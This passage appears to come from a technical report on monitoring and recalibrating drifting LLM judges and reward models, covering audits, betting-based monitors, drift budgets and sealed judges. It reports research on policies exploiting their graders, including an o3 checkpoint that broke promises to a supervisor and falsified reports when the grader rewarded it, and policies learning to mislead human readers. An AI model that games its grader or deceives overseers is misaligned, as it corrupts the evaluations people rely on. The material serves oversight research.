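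Mistral's new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. It failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in scores, and on a separate set of code reviews the scores didn't bunch at all. A test on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will behave on another.

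Drift can improve a judge. The new Gemma's ranking of the pool correlated with human reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models, so the reordering that made its scores incompatible with the old ones seems to have been an improvement. But a newer model isn't reliably a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive MiniMax releases on three collections of labelled comparisons and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine tests.

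### A small audit before an update

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes an audit of about 200 calls to the judges. The old and new versions score the anchors, and the developer checks for the most serious fault first:

1. **Bunching.** If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, the developer shouldn't use the new judge.
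2. **Order.** If the two versions' rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself on a second pass, the developer should rescore old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. **Shift.** If the versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions about which items pass, the developer should fit a correction on the anchors.

About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose the judges whose scores hadn't collapsed, provided the set included both sound and flawed proposals.

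These thresholds were chosen after much of the study's data had been examined, then tested on two further pairs. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit correctly showed that a correction was needed but underestimated the shift. The new judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on 220 other proposals. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of pass decisions in the anchor set and 33% in the larger set. A correction fitted on the anchors reduced disagreement in the larger set to 19%.

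The second threshold seems too strict. Rankings fell below it for all four pairs with the necessary data, including Qwen and GPT, whose changes the study treats mainly as shifts. A developer who followed the rule literally would almost never reach the third step, so the rule should probably allow for small differences.

Only the comparison of sound with flawed anchors uses human judgement. The other checks compare two versions of the evaluator, so they can show that it has changed but not whether it has got worse. Because they need no human judgement, the service can run them at every weekly update. It should compare each version with the January one as well as with last week's, because ten shifts of 0.02 in the same direction could each pass unnoticed but add up to 0.20.

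Chu and colleagues similarly tested J-Zero's self-updating judge on the same labelled pairs after every round. Its average accuracy rose steadily from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain, 3.7 points, in chat. This is good evidence that the judge kept its general ability while it trained on model-made labels. But accuracy on pairs can't reveal a uniform shift in the judge's scores, because such a shift leaves every comparison unchanged.

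### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

An audit works when the developer knows an update is coming. *Who Drifted* deals with a judge that may change without notice, for example when its host installs a new version. Detecting such a change requires a test that the developer can read after every new score.

An ordinary statistical test doesn't allow repeated looks at the data. At the 5% level, if nothing has changed, it raises a false alarm one time in 20 when the developer looks once. With 20 independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about repeated looks back to the 1940s and describes a group of tests that avoid the problem. It explains these tests as a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that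 nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy can be expected to make a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence that something has changed, and the sceptic may stop or continue at any time.

*Who Drifted* applies this to an anchor set:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside a number of human-labelled items. The judge scores them all, which gives its usual gap from the human labels.
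2. While the judge works through new outputs, it also scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth output.
3. Each new gap multiplies the sceptic's money by a factor e, which is above 1 if the gap has moved in the direction of the bet.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a fixed threshold.

The factor for the i-th anchor score, and the money after n of them, are

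$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\, s\,(q - g_i), \qquad W_n = e_1 \times e_2 \times \cdots \times e_n$$

Here g is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average of g before monitoring started. The stake λ may depend only on earlier scores. The sign s is +1 for a bet that the judge has become stricter and −1 for a bet that it has become more lenient.

Suppose a judge previously scored the anchors 0.04 above their human labels on average, so q is (0.04 + 1)/2, or 0.52. It now scores an anchor 0.16 below its label, so g is 0.42. With a stake of 1, the money bet on the judge having become stricter grows by a factor of 1.10. If every anchor had the same gap, the money would pass 100 after 49 anchor scores. Real gaps vary around their average, which slows the growth.

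False alarms stay rare because the game is fair when the judge hasn't changed. The anchors come up at random, so their gaps still average q and each bet has an expected profit of zero. The stake is capped so that the money can't fall below zero. Someone who starts such a game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, stopping at 100 would give an expected profit, which a fair game rules out. There are ten games, one for each direction in each of the five qualities scored, so the chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

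### How many anchor scores it takes

*Who Drifted* tested the method on stored human ratings of chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset. It simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which the judge changed after the 300th. In one test, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average score for most qualities by 0.02 to 0.07. The table shows how often the monitor detected the change in 60 simulated streams.

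| Anchors | Scored after every | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20th output | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8th output | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5th output | 100% | 83% |

Even with the largest budget, the typical alarm came about 500 outputs after the change.

The betting formula helps explain these results. A shift of 0.07 moves g by 0.035, so with a stake of 1 it takes about 134 anchor scores for the money to reach 100. The 900 outputs after the change allow 45 anchor scores if one is taken at every 20th output, and 180 if one is taken at every 5th. The frequency of scoring must therefore account for much of the improvement, and scoring more often requires more calls to the judge but no more human labels. Because the study increased the number of anchors at the same time, it can't show whether 200 human labels were necessary.

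On streams without drift, the largest budget produced a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs. An ordinary test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams. A traditional change-detection method, with its threshold tuned on separate drift-free streams, kept false alarms below 10% but detected the change of Gemini model in only 8% and 40% of streams.

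### Attributing a fall in scores

When a judge becomes stricter, the scores of new outputs fall too, and the developer may conclude that the product has got worse. *Who Drifted* therefore adds a second monitor for the system under test, which for the news service is the policy. A cheap judge scores every output, the main judge scores a sample, and the method combines the scores much as prediction-powered inference does. The monitor uses a betting test to detect whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level, with a separate bet for each quality and topic. A version that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in only one of them.

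The method then attributes the drift by comparing the two alarms:

- **No alarm:** it reports no drift.
- **An anchor alarm, either first or within a set number of outputs after the system alarm:** it reports that the judge has changed.
- **A system alarm with no anchor alarm in that time:** it reports that the system has got worse.

The rule relies on the anchors' text never changing, which means a worse policy can't affect them. The chance of wrongly attributing a policy's decline to the judge is therefore at most 10%. The chance of the opposite mistake has no such limit, because a stricter judge can set off both alarms, and the anchor alarm may go off second. When the study gave the judge stricter instructions and waited 50 outputs for the anchor alarm, the rule wrongly attributed the decline to the policy in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Waiting 300 outputs reduced these errors to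 10 on chatbot answers and from 5 to none on summaries.

Having too few anchor scores can lead to a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than a slow alarm. With 50 anchors scored at every 20th output, and a simulated judge that had become 0.25 stricter, the rule wrongly attributed the drift to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. A developer who trusted that result would have tried to fix a product that had nothing wrong with it.

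The news service would have to adapt the method in two ways. A self-updating evaluator changes at every update, so the claim that nothing has changed is false from the first week, and a sensitive enough monitor will eventually raise an alarm over a trivial change or even an improvement. The service could instead bet that the gap has moved by more than a tolerated amount, as the system monitor already does with its allowance of 0.05. The rule also treats two alarms close together as a sign that the judge has changed, but this doesn't show whether the system has changed too. If the service retrains both models every week, the alarms would usually come close together, and it would have to correct the evaluator before it could tell whether the policy had declined.

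### Where fixed anchors fail

The service pays for the human labels on its anchors once and can reuse them at every update, but as with audit labels, it must not use them to train the evaluator or to choose between versions. If the evaluator has learned them, its gap on the anchors can stay near zero while its bias towards long summaries grows everywhere else.

Anchors also stop being useful when they no longer resemble what the policy writes. If the anchors are 40 to 80 words long and the policy now writes 200-word summaries, the evaluator's scores for long summaries can drift while its scores for the anchors stay the same. Drift confined to one topic is also hard to detect, because *Who Drifted* pools the anchors from all topics.

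Both monitors can miss overoptimisation. Suppose the evaluator is frozen and the policy learns to exploit it. The anchors' scores stay the same, because neither their text nor the evaluator has changed. The system monitor checks for falling scores, but the policy's scores are rising. Neither monitor would raise an alarm, even as readers liked the summaries less and less. Only human labels on current outputs would show the problem.

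Netflix collects such labels for an LLM judge that checks short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, weighted towards newer titles. At least three people label each one, and the majority decides. The team then measures how well the judge and each individual rater match the majority, and requires

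$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean of the raters} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of the raters}$$

where M is a measure such as the share of bad explanations caught. If three raters catch 88%, 92% and 96%, their standard deviation is 4 points and the judge has to catch at least 84%. The team also applies the rule separately to new titles, where it expects drift to appear first.

Because the limit depends on how much the raters differ, the judge isn't penalised for a sample that people also find difficult. But careless rating also loosens the limit. If the raters caught 70%, 85% and 100%, a judge that caught only 55% would pass. A few hidden items with agreed answers would help distinguish difficult samples from careless raters.

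The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test, so the test did not show whether the rule can catch real drift. Reviewers who read the samples did find faults that did not show up in the agreement figures, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural settings. This sampling requires at least 900 human verdicts a week, while 200 anchors with three verdicts each need 600 once.

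Automatic methods could help the service decide when to buy fresh labels. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses a betting test that learns from past text how the data may have shifted, because measures chosen in advance can miss the direction of a change. Such an alarm would show that the policy's writing had changed, but not whether readers minded.

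A panel of judges can also help identify doubtful verdicts without human labels. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk that a panel's majority is wrong from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements and how their verdicts respond to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. On stored votes from Chatbot Arena, the majority was wrong on 34% of all items and on 19.5% of the half that the method rated safest. The method can therefore help choose which items people should read, but it misses too many errors to replace a human check.

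Old anchor labels become misleading when the human standard moves. If the service's editors now want every summary of a medical study to give the number of patients, an evaluator that has learned this will move away from the old labels and set off the anchor alarm, while one that hasn't will pass. *Who Drifted* acknowledges the problem and recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. After an alarm, the service could have its editors judge some of the anchors again before it corrects the evaluator. If their verdicts have moved in the same direction as the evaluator's scores, retraining the evaluator on the old labels would make it worse.

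## How long an evaluator can run between recalibrations

Overoptimisation may not trigger either of the monitors in *Who Drifted*, so the news service can't wait for an alarm before it collects fresh labels on current summaries. It needs a recalibration interval, a limit on how long or how heavily it will use the evaluator between calibrations. It has to choose the first interval before it knows how fast the evaluator drifts.

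### Five methods from metrology

Laboratories also have to decide how long to use scales and thermometers between calibrations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publish joint guidelines on this, and the current edition is available in Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022). The guidelines treat the first interval as a judgement about risk. A technically competent person estimates how long the instrument will probably stay within its permitted error, given the required uncertainty, the expected use, its tendency to wear and any published data on similar devices. New instruments need more frequent calibration at first, to reveal trends. The laboratory should then keep revising the interval, unless a standard prescribes a fixed one.

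The guidelines describe five methods of revision and rate each for reliability and effort.

| Method | What determines the interval | Reliability | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | The latest calibration result | Medium | Low |
| Control chart | The trend over many calibrations | High | High |
| Time in use | A count of use instead of the calendar | Medium | Medium |
| In-service check | A quick, frequent test | High | Low |
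| Other statistical methods | Records of one instrument or many similar ones | Medium | High |

Under the staircase method, a laboratory lengthens the interval after a good calibration and shortens it after a bad one. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (ILAC and OIML, 2007), the older English edition, gives the example of extending the interval if the error is within 80% of the permitted maximum. The news service could permit an average error of 0.05 and wait longer after any check that finds less than 0.04. But a check with 256 labels has a sampling margin of error of 0.05. If the evaluator's true error were exactly 0.05, the check would still find less than 0.04 about a third of the time, and the service would extend the interval even though the evaluator was already at the permitted limit.

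ILAC and OIML also warn against using this method to reach very long intervals, because a laboratory that finds a fault late may have to withdraw many results. A developer can't undo training with a faulty evaluator in the same way. In Wolf's experiments, a badly overoptimised policy did not recover when it continued training with a new evaluator.

A control chart plots calibration results against time. The laboratory uses the plot to calculate how fast the instrument drifts and how much its results scatter, then works out the best interval between calibrations. The news service could plot its evaluator's average error against update rounds. The method requires knowing a lot about how the instrument varies, and that knowledge is hard to get for an evaluator that changes with every retraining.

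A standard lamp drifts according to how long it has burned, so a laboratory can schedule its recalibration by hours of use instead of months. An evaluator's schedule could count update rounds or training steps. This method doesn't suit instruments that also deteriorate in storage, and an evaluator can likewise become outdated while it isn't being trained. If the service pauses all training during an election campaign, what its readers want from a summary may still change by the end.

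For an in-service check, the laboratory builds a "black box" that tests a few of an instrument's critical properties at least once a day. The instrument goes back for a full calibration only if it fails a test. *Who Drifted* proposes rescoring anchors, which works the same way and has the same two weaknesses. The box can miss a fault in a property it doesn't test, just as anchors can miss drift on a new kind of summary that none of them resembles. The box can also change, so it needs its own recalibration interval, and anchor labels likewise need periodic renewal.

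The remaining statistical methods work best with records from many identical instruments. A developer that trains 50 evaluators the same way could count how many are still accurate after five rounds and after ten. The news service has only one evaluator. Even if it had a separate one for each topic, they might all fail together if they shared a base model and trained the same policy.

### A drift budget

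Suppose a control chart has shown the service how fast its evaluator drifts. Let E be the largest average error it will tolerate and δ the drift per round, always in the same direction. A calibration with n labels leaves a chance error of up to kσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single errors and k = 2 gives about 95% coverage. If the service corrects the whole measured error and then waits m rounds, it stays within its tolerance as long as

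$$\frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} + m\delta \le E$$

The term mδ is the drift budget, the part of the tolerance reserved for drift. A larger calibration sample leaves more room for drift, so the service can wait longer before the next one. To find the cheapest combination, let a be the part of E that goes to chance error. Then n = (kσ/a)² and m = (E − a)/δ, and the number of labels per round is

$$\frac{n}{m} = \frac{k^2\sigma^2\delta}{a^2(E-a)}$$

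This is smallest when a²(E − a) is largest, which happens at a = 2E/3. The service should therefore spend two thirds of its tolerance on chance error and one third on drift:

$$n = \left(\frac{3k\sigma}{2E}\right)^2, \qquad m = \frac{E}{3\delta}, \qquad \frac{n}{m} = \frac{27\,k^2\sigma^2\delta}{4E^3}$$

With E = 0.05, k = 2, σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.005, the service needs 576 labels every 3.3 rounds, or about 173 a round. The input values are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes full correction at every calibration. In practice the service has to wait a whole number of rounds between calibrations.

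| Rounds between calibrations | Labels per calibration | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 | 317 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 523 | 174 |
| 4 | 712 | 178 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 205 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 800 |

Any recalibration interval from two to five rounds requires roughly the same number of labels, so the service doesn't have to choose the exact best one. Waiting much longer is a more serious mistake, because at ten rounds drift alone uses up the whole tolerance and no number of labels is enough.

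The number of labels needed per year grows in proportion to δ/E³, so doubling the drift δ doubles it, and halving the tolerance E multiplies it by eight. With 5,200 labels a year, the service can meet a tolerance of 0.06 by collecting 400 labels every four weeks. If it calibrated every week with 100 labels, the error could reach 0.085, nearly all of it chance error. If it calibrated every quarter with 1,300 labels, the error could reach 0.087, most of it drift.

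A rolling average does better than any of these. The service could collect 100 labels every week and correct the evaluator by its average error over the last six weeks. With 600 labels, the chance error is 0.033. The average is at most 3.5 rounds out of date, which adds 0.0175, so the total error is about 0.05.

### Drift that wanders

Drift in a constant direction is the worst case for a given change per round. If each retraining is as likely to raise the error as to lower it, the changes partly cancel. Let τ be the standard deviation of the change in one round. After m rounds the variance from drift is mτ², and it adds to the variance of the chance error:

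$$k\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + m\tau^2} \le E$$

The cheapest solution divides the permitted variance equally between the two sources:

$$n = \frac{2k^2\sigma^2}{E^2}, \qquad m = \frac{E^2}{2k^2\tau^2}$$

With τ = 0.005 and the other values as before, the service needs 512 labels every 12.5 rounds, or about 41 per round. This illustration again assumes full correction. The number of labels needed per round now scales as τ²/E⁴, so halving the tolerance E multiplies it by 16.

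The typical change per round is the same size in both examples, yet steady drift requires about four times as many labels. It is hard to tell quickly which kind of drift an evaluator has. The difference between two calibrations with 576 labels each would have a standard deviation of 0.024 from chance alone, while steady drift would move the error by only 0.017 between them. If the drift were steady, fitting a line through six calibrations would estimate its rate to within about half its value, but this would take about 17 weeks and 3,456 labels.

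Until it has that evidence, the service should assume steady drift, because random retraining errors may cancel out, but overoptimisation mostly pushes the error in one direction.

### When the drift rate is wrong

The service needs a drift budget because δ is only a cautious estimate, and the schedule fails if the real drift is faster than estimated. If the service knew δ exactly, it could subtract the expected drift in advance, much as Germany's metrology institute published year-by-year corrections for the worn kilogram standards.

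Suppose drift starts at 0.005 a round and grows by 10% every round, reaching 0.013 after ten rounds. A service that still calibrates every three rounds with 523 labels would then let the error reach about 0.074. To stay within 0.05, it would have to calibrate after nearly every round and collect about 450 labels a round instead of 174.

It is also optimistic to assume that recalibration corrects all of the evaluator's error. Subtracting the average error doesn't remove any errors that run in opposite directions on different topics. If the service retrains the evaluator instead, the remaining error is unknown until the service checks the new version against audit labels.

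### Policies that side with their grader

Some evidence suggests that training pressure could make drift speed up. A policy can earn a high score by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever its grader (the process that scores it) rewards. When these coincide, its behaviour doesn't show which it is following. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

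They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

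where logit p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive value means that the model sides with its grader. The team also compared the grader with users and with an invented European law.

The experiment used four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. When the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap between those two changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to such documents.

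Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. For coding style, two of the four main tests showed a clear increase and the others gave mixed evidence. Højmark and colleagues caution that all their findings about change during training come from a single run.

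The experiments measured the policy's behaviour, not the error in its grader's scores, so they can't supply a value for δ. But a policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader is more likely to exploit any fault it detects, so the evaluator could lose accuracy faster late in a run than early on. Instruments are usually checked often at first and less often later, which would be the wrong schedule in that case. Drift could also slow if the policy changes less with each round. The service would have to keep checking late in the run to find out which happens.

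Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could give early warning of a faulty grader. Measuring the gap needs no human labels, but measuring it for coding style took 36 fine-tuned copies of each o3 checkpoint, which is too many for a weekly check.

### Weeks, rounds, steps or distance

An evaluator's recalibration interval could use several units, just as a car often has a service interval in both months and kilometres because some parts age with time and others with use.

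| Unit | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Changes in the news and in readers' standards | How much training took place |
| Update rounds | Retraining of the evaluator | How large each update was |
| Training steps | Pressure on the policy to score higher | Whether its writing changed |
| KL divergence from the policy's start | How far its writing has moved | Changes in readers or in the evaluator |

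Bai's two reward models agreed for roughly 150,000 training samples before their scores diverged. The news service couldn't use that number as its own limit, because with a different policy or learning rate the scores could diverge after far fewer or far more samples.

Measuring the interval between recalibrations by distance has some theoretical support. In Gao's experiments with a simulated human, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed αd − βd², where d² is the KL divergence. If the evaluator's own score kept rising as αd, it would overrate the policy by βd², so the error would grow by the same amount for every unit of KL divergence, which is the assumption behind the drift budget. Under reinforcement learning the corresponding term is βd log d, which grows more slowly than the divergence at large distances, so a limit based on divergence would be cautious.

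Two policies with the same KL divergence can differ in quality. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) varied the number of updates to a small summarisation policy before each retraining of its reward model, with a gold model in place of human judges. Longer intervals gave higher gold scores, both at the end of training and at the same KL divergence.

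This result seems to contradict the advice to refresh often. The paper's explanation is that the training algorithm uses a value function to predict future reward, and this function predicts poorly for a while after each change of reward model, which can misdirect the policy. An interval of 10,000 did significantly worse, possibly because the value function was still inaccurate for much of it. Shorter intervals did better early on, so they may suit a developer who can run only a few policy updates.

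More rounds of retraining still helped. In a separate test with one run per setting, the policy's win rate was 59.7% under ordinary training, 68.6% with two iterations of the method, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five. But frequent retraining can have a drawback that frequent checking doesn't, because checking doesn't change the reward model.

The news service could recalibrate after, for example, three rounds, a month or a set rise in KL divergence, whichever comes first.

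### Corrections on a schedule or after an error

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared scheduled corrections of an LLM judge with corrections triggered by its errors. The judge rated e-commerce chatbot conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity, and the reference was the average of three stored human ratings. Each correction changed the judge's instructions but not its weights. In one type of test, most ratings were low at first, and the mix changed abruptly after the 214th of 500 items.

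The schedule corrected the judge after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 items. Each interval was about 50% longer than the one before, regardless of how well the judge was doing. One correction method rewrote the judge's scoring criteria. With the rewritten criteria, the judge's average error was 58% lower than with its original instructions just before the mix of items changed, but 12% higher just after.

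The next correction, after item 265, didn't reduce the average error, which was 0.66 before it and 0.69 after it. The error fell to 0.52 only after the last correction. This is probably because the method chose between new criteria by testing them on labels from one interval earlier. For the correction at item 265, those labels came from items 96 to 163, all from before the change.

The alternative to correcting the judge on a schedule was to correct it whenever its average error over the latest 20 or 50 items reached a threshold. With 20 items and a threshold of 0.4, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the schedule. With another correction method, it was 0.49, compared with 0.59 on the schedule (or 0.55 in a different table in the paper).

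These results favour quick correction, but they don't show that a trigger beats a schedule with the same number of corrections. The schedule allowed only six corrections, while the trigger allowed up to 25 and probably fired often, since the judge's average error over the whole stream was above the threshold. The trigger also needed a human rating for every item, so it saved no labels. Kleinkop and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and note that real feedback would be slower, sparser and noisier.

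At Netflix, Kong and colleagues report, people check the judge every week but don't correct it every time. The team retunes the judge's instructions when the judge falls below the limit, or when a recurring fault leads experts to revise the labelling guidelines. No check failed in the five-week test, so the team has tried retuning after a failed check only offline. This arrangement would suit the news service because it avoids changing an evaluator in response to chance errors.

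Frequent human labels have a clearer benefit when training a reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared three schedules. One fitted the reward model once, after collecting all the labels. Another refitted it after every 25,600 labels, each time on answers from a newer policy, and the third updated it after every 64. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the human labels. Both schedules with updates did much better than the one without. When the team also requested labels for the pairs of answers the reward model was least certain about, fewer than 20,000 labels achieved as much as 200,000 did without updates.

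Asghari and colleagues state that the benefit grows as the period gets shorter, but they tested only one period between the two extremes. Their fastest schedule also used a different training algorithm, so the shorter period may not explain all of its advantage. Updating after every batch could be harmful, since earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Every label came from the simulated human, so the experiments don't show how long a reward model could run on its own labels.

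### What developers have disclosed

A few developers have described how often they refresh their evaluators or the data around them.

| Developer or system | Year | What changes or gets checked | How often | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2022 | Reward models and policies | Roughly weekly | New comparisons by crowdworkers |
| Meta's Llama 2 | 2023 | Reward models and policies | Weekly | New human comparisons |
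| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 2025 | The critic | Repeatedly during training | Tasks with checkable answers |
| Netflix | 2026 | A check of the judge, with retuning after a failed check or a change of guidelines | Weekly | At least three people per item |
| Qwen-CUA | 2026 | Training data and tasks | Before each training run | Demonstrations by models and people, and automatic checks |

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), the last entry, describes a training schedule for an agent rather than a reward model. The agent operates computers and learns partly from tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Before each run, developers look at what the current model still fails to do, collect new demonstrations and select new tasks. They then restart from the same early checkpoint instead of the latest agent, so that the new agent doesn't inherit drift from earlier runs.

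Netflix gives the most detail about its checks, including the sample size and the rule for raising an alert, but withholds the judge's identity and criteria. The weekly cycles at Anthropic and Meta show that a developer can collect human labels and retrain that often, but not that a week is short enough or that a month would be too long. To show either, a developer would have to publish the evaluator's error against fresh human labels after one round, two rounds and so on, with no correction in between.

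## Accepting an update and correcting past scores

Until developers publish such figures, the news service has to choose its recalibration interval partly by guesswork, and a fault may affect several versions of the policy before a check finds it. The service can limit the damage by testing each new version before it replaces the old one. It also needs a plan for the scores and policies that a faulty evaluator has already produced.

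### Why the training evaluator should not decide alone

After each update round, the developer has to decide whether to keep the new policy. Reusing the evaluator that trained it takes the least effort, but training raises that evaluator's score whether the summaries improve or the policy exploits a fault in the evaluator. In Zhou's self-play experiment, a developer who relied on the judge's pass rate would have kept a policy that was no more accurate than before. The mistake carries over into later rounds because the kept policy generates the next round's training data.

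Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Keep or Roll Back?*, give the decision to a sealed judge, an evaluator outside the training loop. The training process can't see its data, parameters or schedule. They tested the idea on robot arms and self-driving software, with four steps in each round:

1. **Seal.** The developer fixes the judge, the pool of test cases and the rule for drawing cases from it.
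2. **Improve.** The loop trains a new policy with its own evaluator only.
3. **Decide.** The old and new policies attempt the same test cases, and the sealed judge scores both.
4. **Reveal.** The developer keeps the new policy or rolls back to the old one. The training process learns only which of these happened.

The third step uses a sequential betting test, like the monitors in *Who Drifted*. After each pair of attempts, the test gives an interval for the average difference between the policies. It accepts the new policy if the interval is entirely above zero and rejects it if the interval is entirely below zero. If the budget runs out first, the developer rolls back. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5% per update, so 52 weekly updates would produce at most 2.6 wrong verdicts on average. This guarantee requires test cases that are independent of both policies, because a policy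 trained on the cases could improve on them without improving elsewhere.

### Two sources of a false gain

A reported gain can be false because the evaluator misjudges the outputs in front of it, which Huang and colleagues call judge error. It can also be real on the loop's own data but fail to carry over to new cases, which they call the transfer gap. The two add up to the difference between the reported gain and the sealed gain:

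$$\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{sealed}} = (\hat\Delta - \Delta_{\text{own}}) + (\Delta_{\text{own}} - \Delta_{\text{sealed}})$$

Here Δ̂ is the gain the evaluator reports, Δ_own is the true gain on the loop's own data, and Δ_sealed is the true gain on the sealed cases. Suppose the news service's evaluator reports a gain of 0.06, but readers find a gain of 0.03 on the same articles and a loss of 0.01 on articles that played no part in training. The evaluator has then overstated the gain by 0.07, of which 0.03 is judge error and 0.04 is the transfer gap.

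The robot arms' false gains came from errors by the judge, a classifier that used the final camera images to determine whether the robot had put an object in a basket. In one round it accepted 65 of 196 failures, many of which looked like successes because the gripper still held the object at the basket's edge. An older copy of the classifier, frozen before training began, also accepted two such failures that the team tested it on, so the fault that the policy exploited was there before retraining.

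In driving, the policy learned both from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore and from its own proposed routes, with a learned critic choosing which ones it should imitate. The sealed judge was a rule-based simulator score from 0 to 1, applied to drives in Boston. Huang and colleagues updated the critic every round, training one version on the simulator's true scores for 2,000 new frames and the other on its own preferences.

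After the first round, the self-labelled critic overstated the gain by 0.095, compared with 0.045 for the critic with true labels. Judge error accounted for 0.070 of the 0.095. The self-labelled critic accepted a worse policy in each of its three runs, while the critic with true labels never did. This is good evidence that a self-updating evaluator can go wrong within a single round, although both critics later tended to understate gains.

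Better labels can't close the transfer gap. Three further runs started from a publicly released driving policy, and all 15 new versions scored higher on the loop's own evaluation frames but lower in Boston. A judge that made no errors on the loop's own frames would still have kept 8 of the 15. The same judge would have kept none of the 45 versions in the main runs, so 8 in 15 is not a general failure rate.

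About 70% of the drop already appeared on new drives in the training cities. By analogy, the news service might detect much of its own transfer gap by testing on new articles about familiar topics, without waiting for a new subject to appear.

Huang and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the loop's own data can detect the transfer gap. For any such data, the new policy could be better or worse on the sealed cases. If the rule accepts the new policy with probability p, the rule is wrong with probability p when the policy is worse and 1 − p when it is better, so the two error rates always add up to 1. This is a worst-case result, because the proof allows the sealed cases to be entirely unrelated to the loop's data. In practice, performance on one set of articles usually helps predict performance on another.

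### How well the sealed test worked

Huang and colleagues checked whether the test was too strict by running it on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they knew from the whole pool. It accepted 11 of the 12 real gains and left the other undecided. It accepted none of the 59 losses or the 5 pairs with almost no difference.

Reading a fixed sample of 50 recorded drives once found 10.8 of the 12 gains on average and used 22% of the frames, while the sequential test found 11.2 and used 53%. The sequential test is worth the extra frames only if the developer wants to look at the results along the way. A service that pays for every verdict may do better to choose the sample size in advance.

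A judge that is independent of the loop also has to be accurate. Huang and colleagues tried five ready-made models as judges of the robot arms. In the round where the loop's own classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures, three of the five models accepted even more. The largest model accepted only 3% of those failures, but it rejected 31% of real successes across all recorded episodes. None of the five matched the simulator's verdicts as often as the loop's classifier did.

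### What carries over to human labels

Nearly all these results use simulator scores as the reference, but the same logic applies to human judgments. When a reader compares the old and new policies' summaries of the same article, the service can score a preference for the new one as +1, a preference for the old one as −1 and no preference as 0. Random inconsistency among readers slows the test but doesn't invalidate its guarantee.

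However, the guarantee covers readers' choices, and a simulator can't be misled by a false claim stated confidently. If the new policy has learned to mislead readers, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the test may accept it with full statistical confidence. The sealed procedure therefore needs the same protections as any human reference, such as having editors read the article first.

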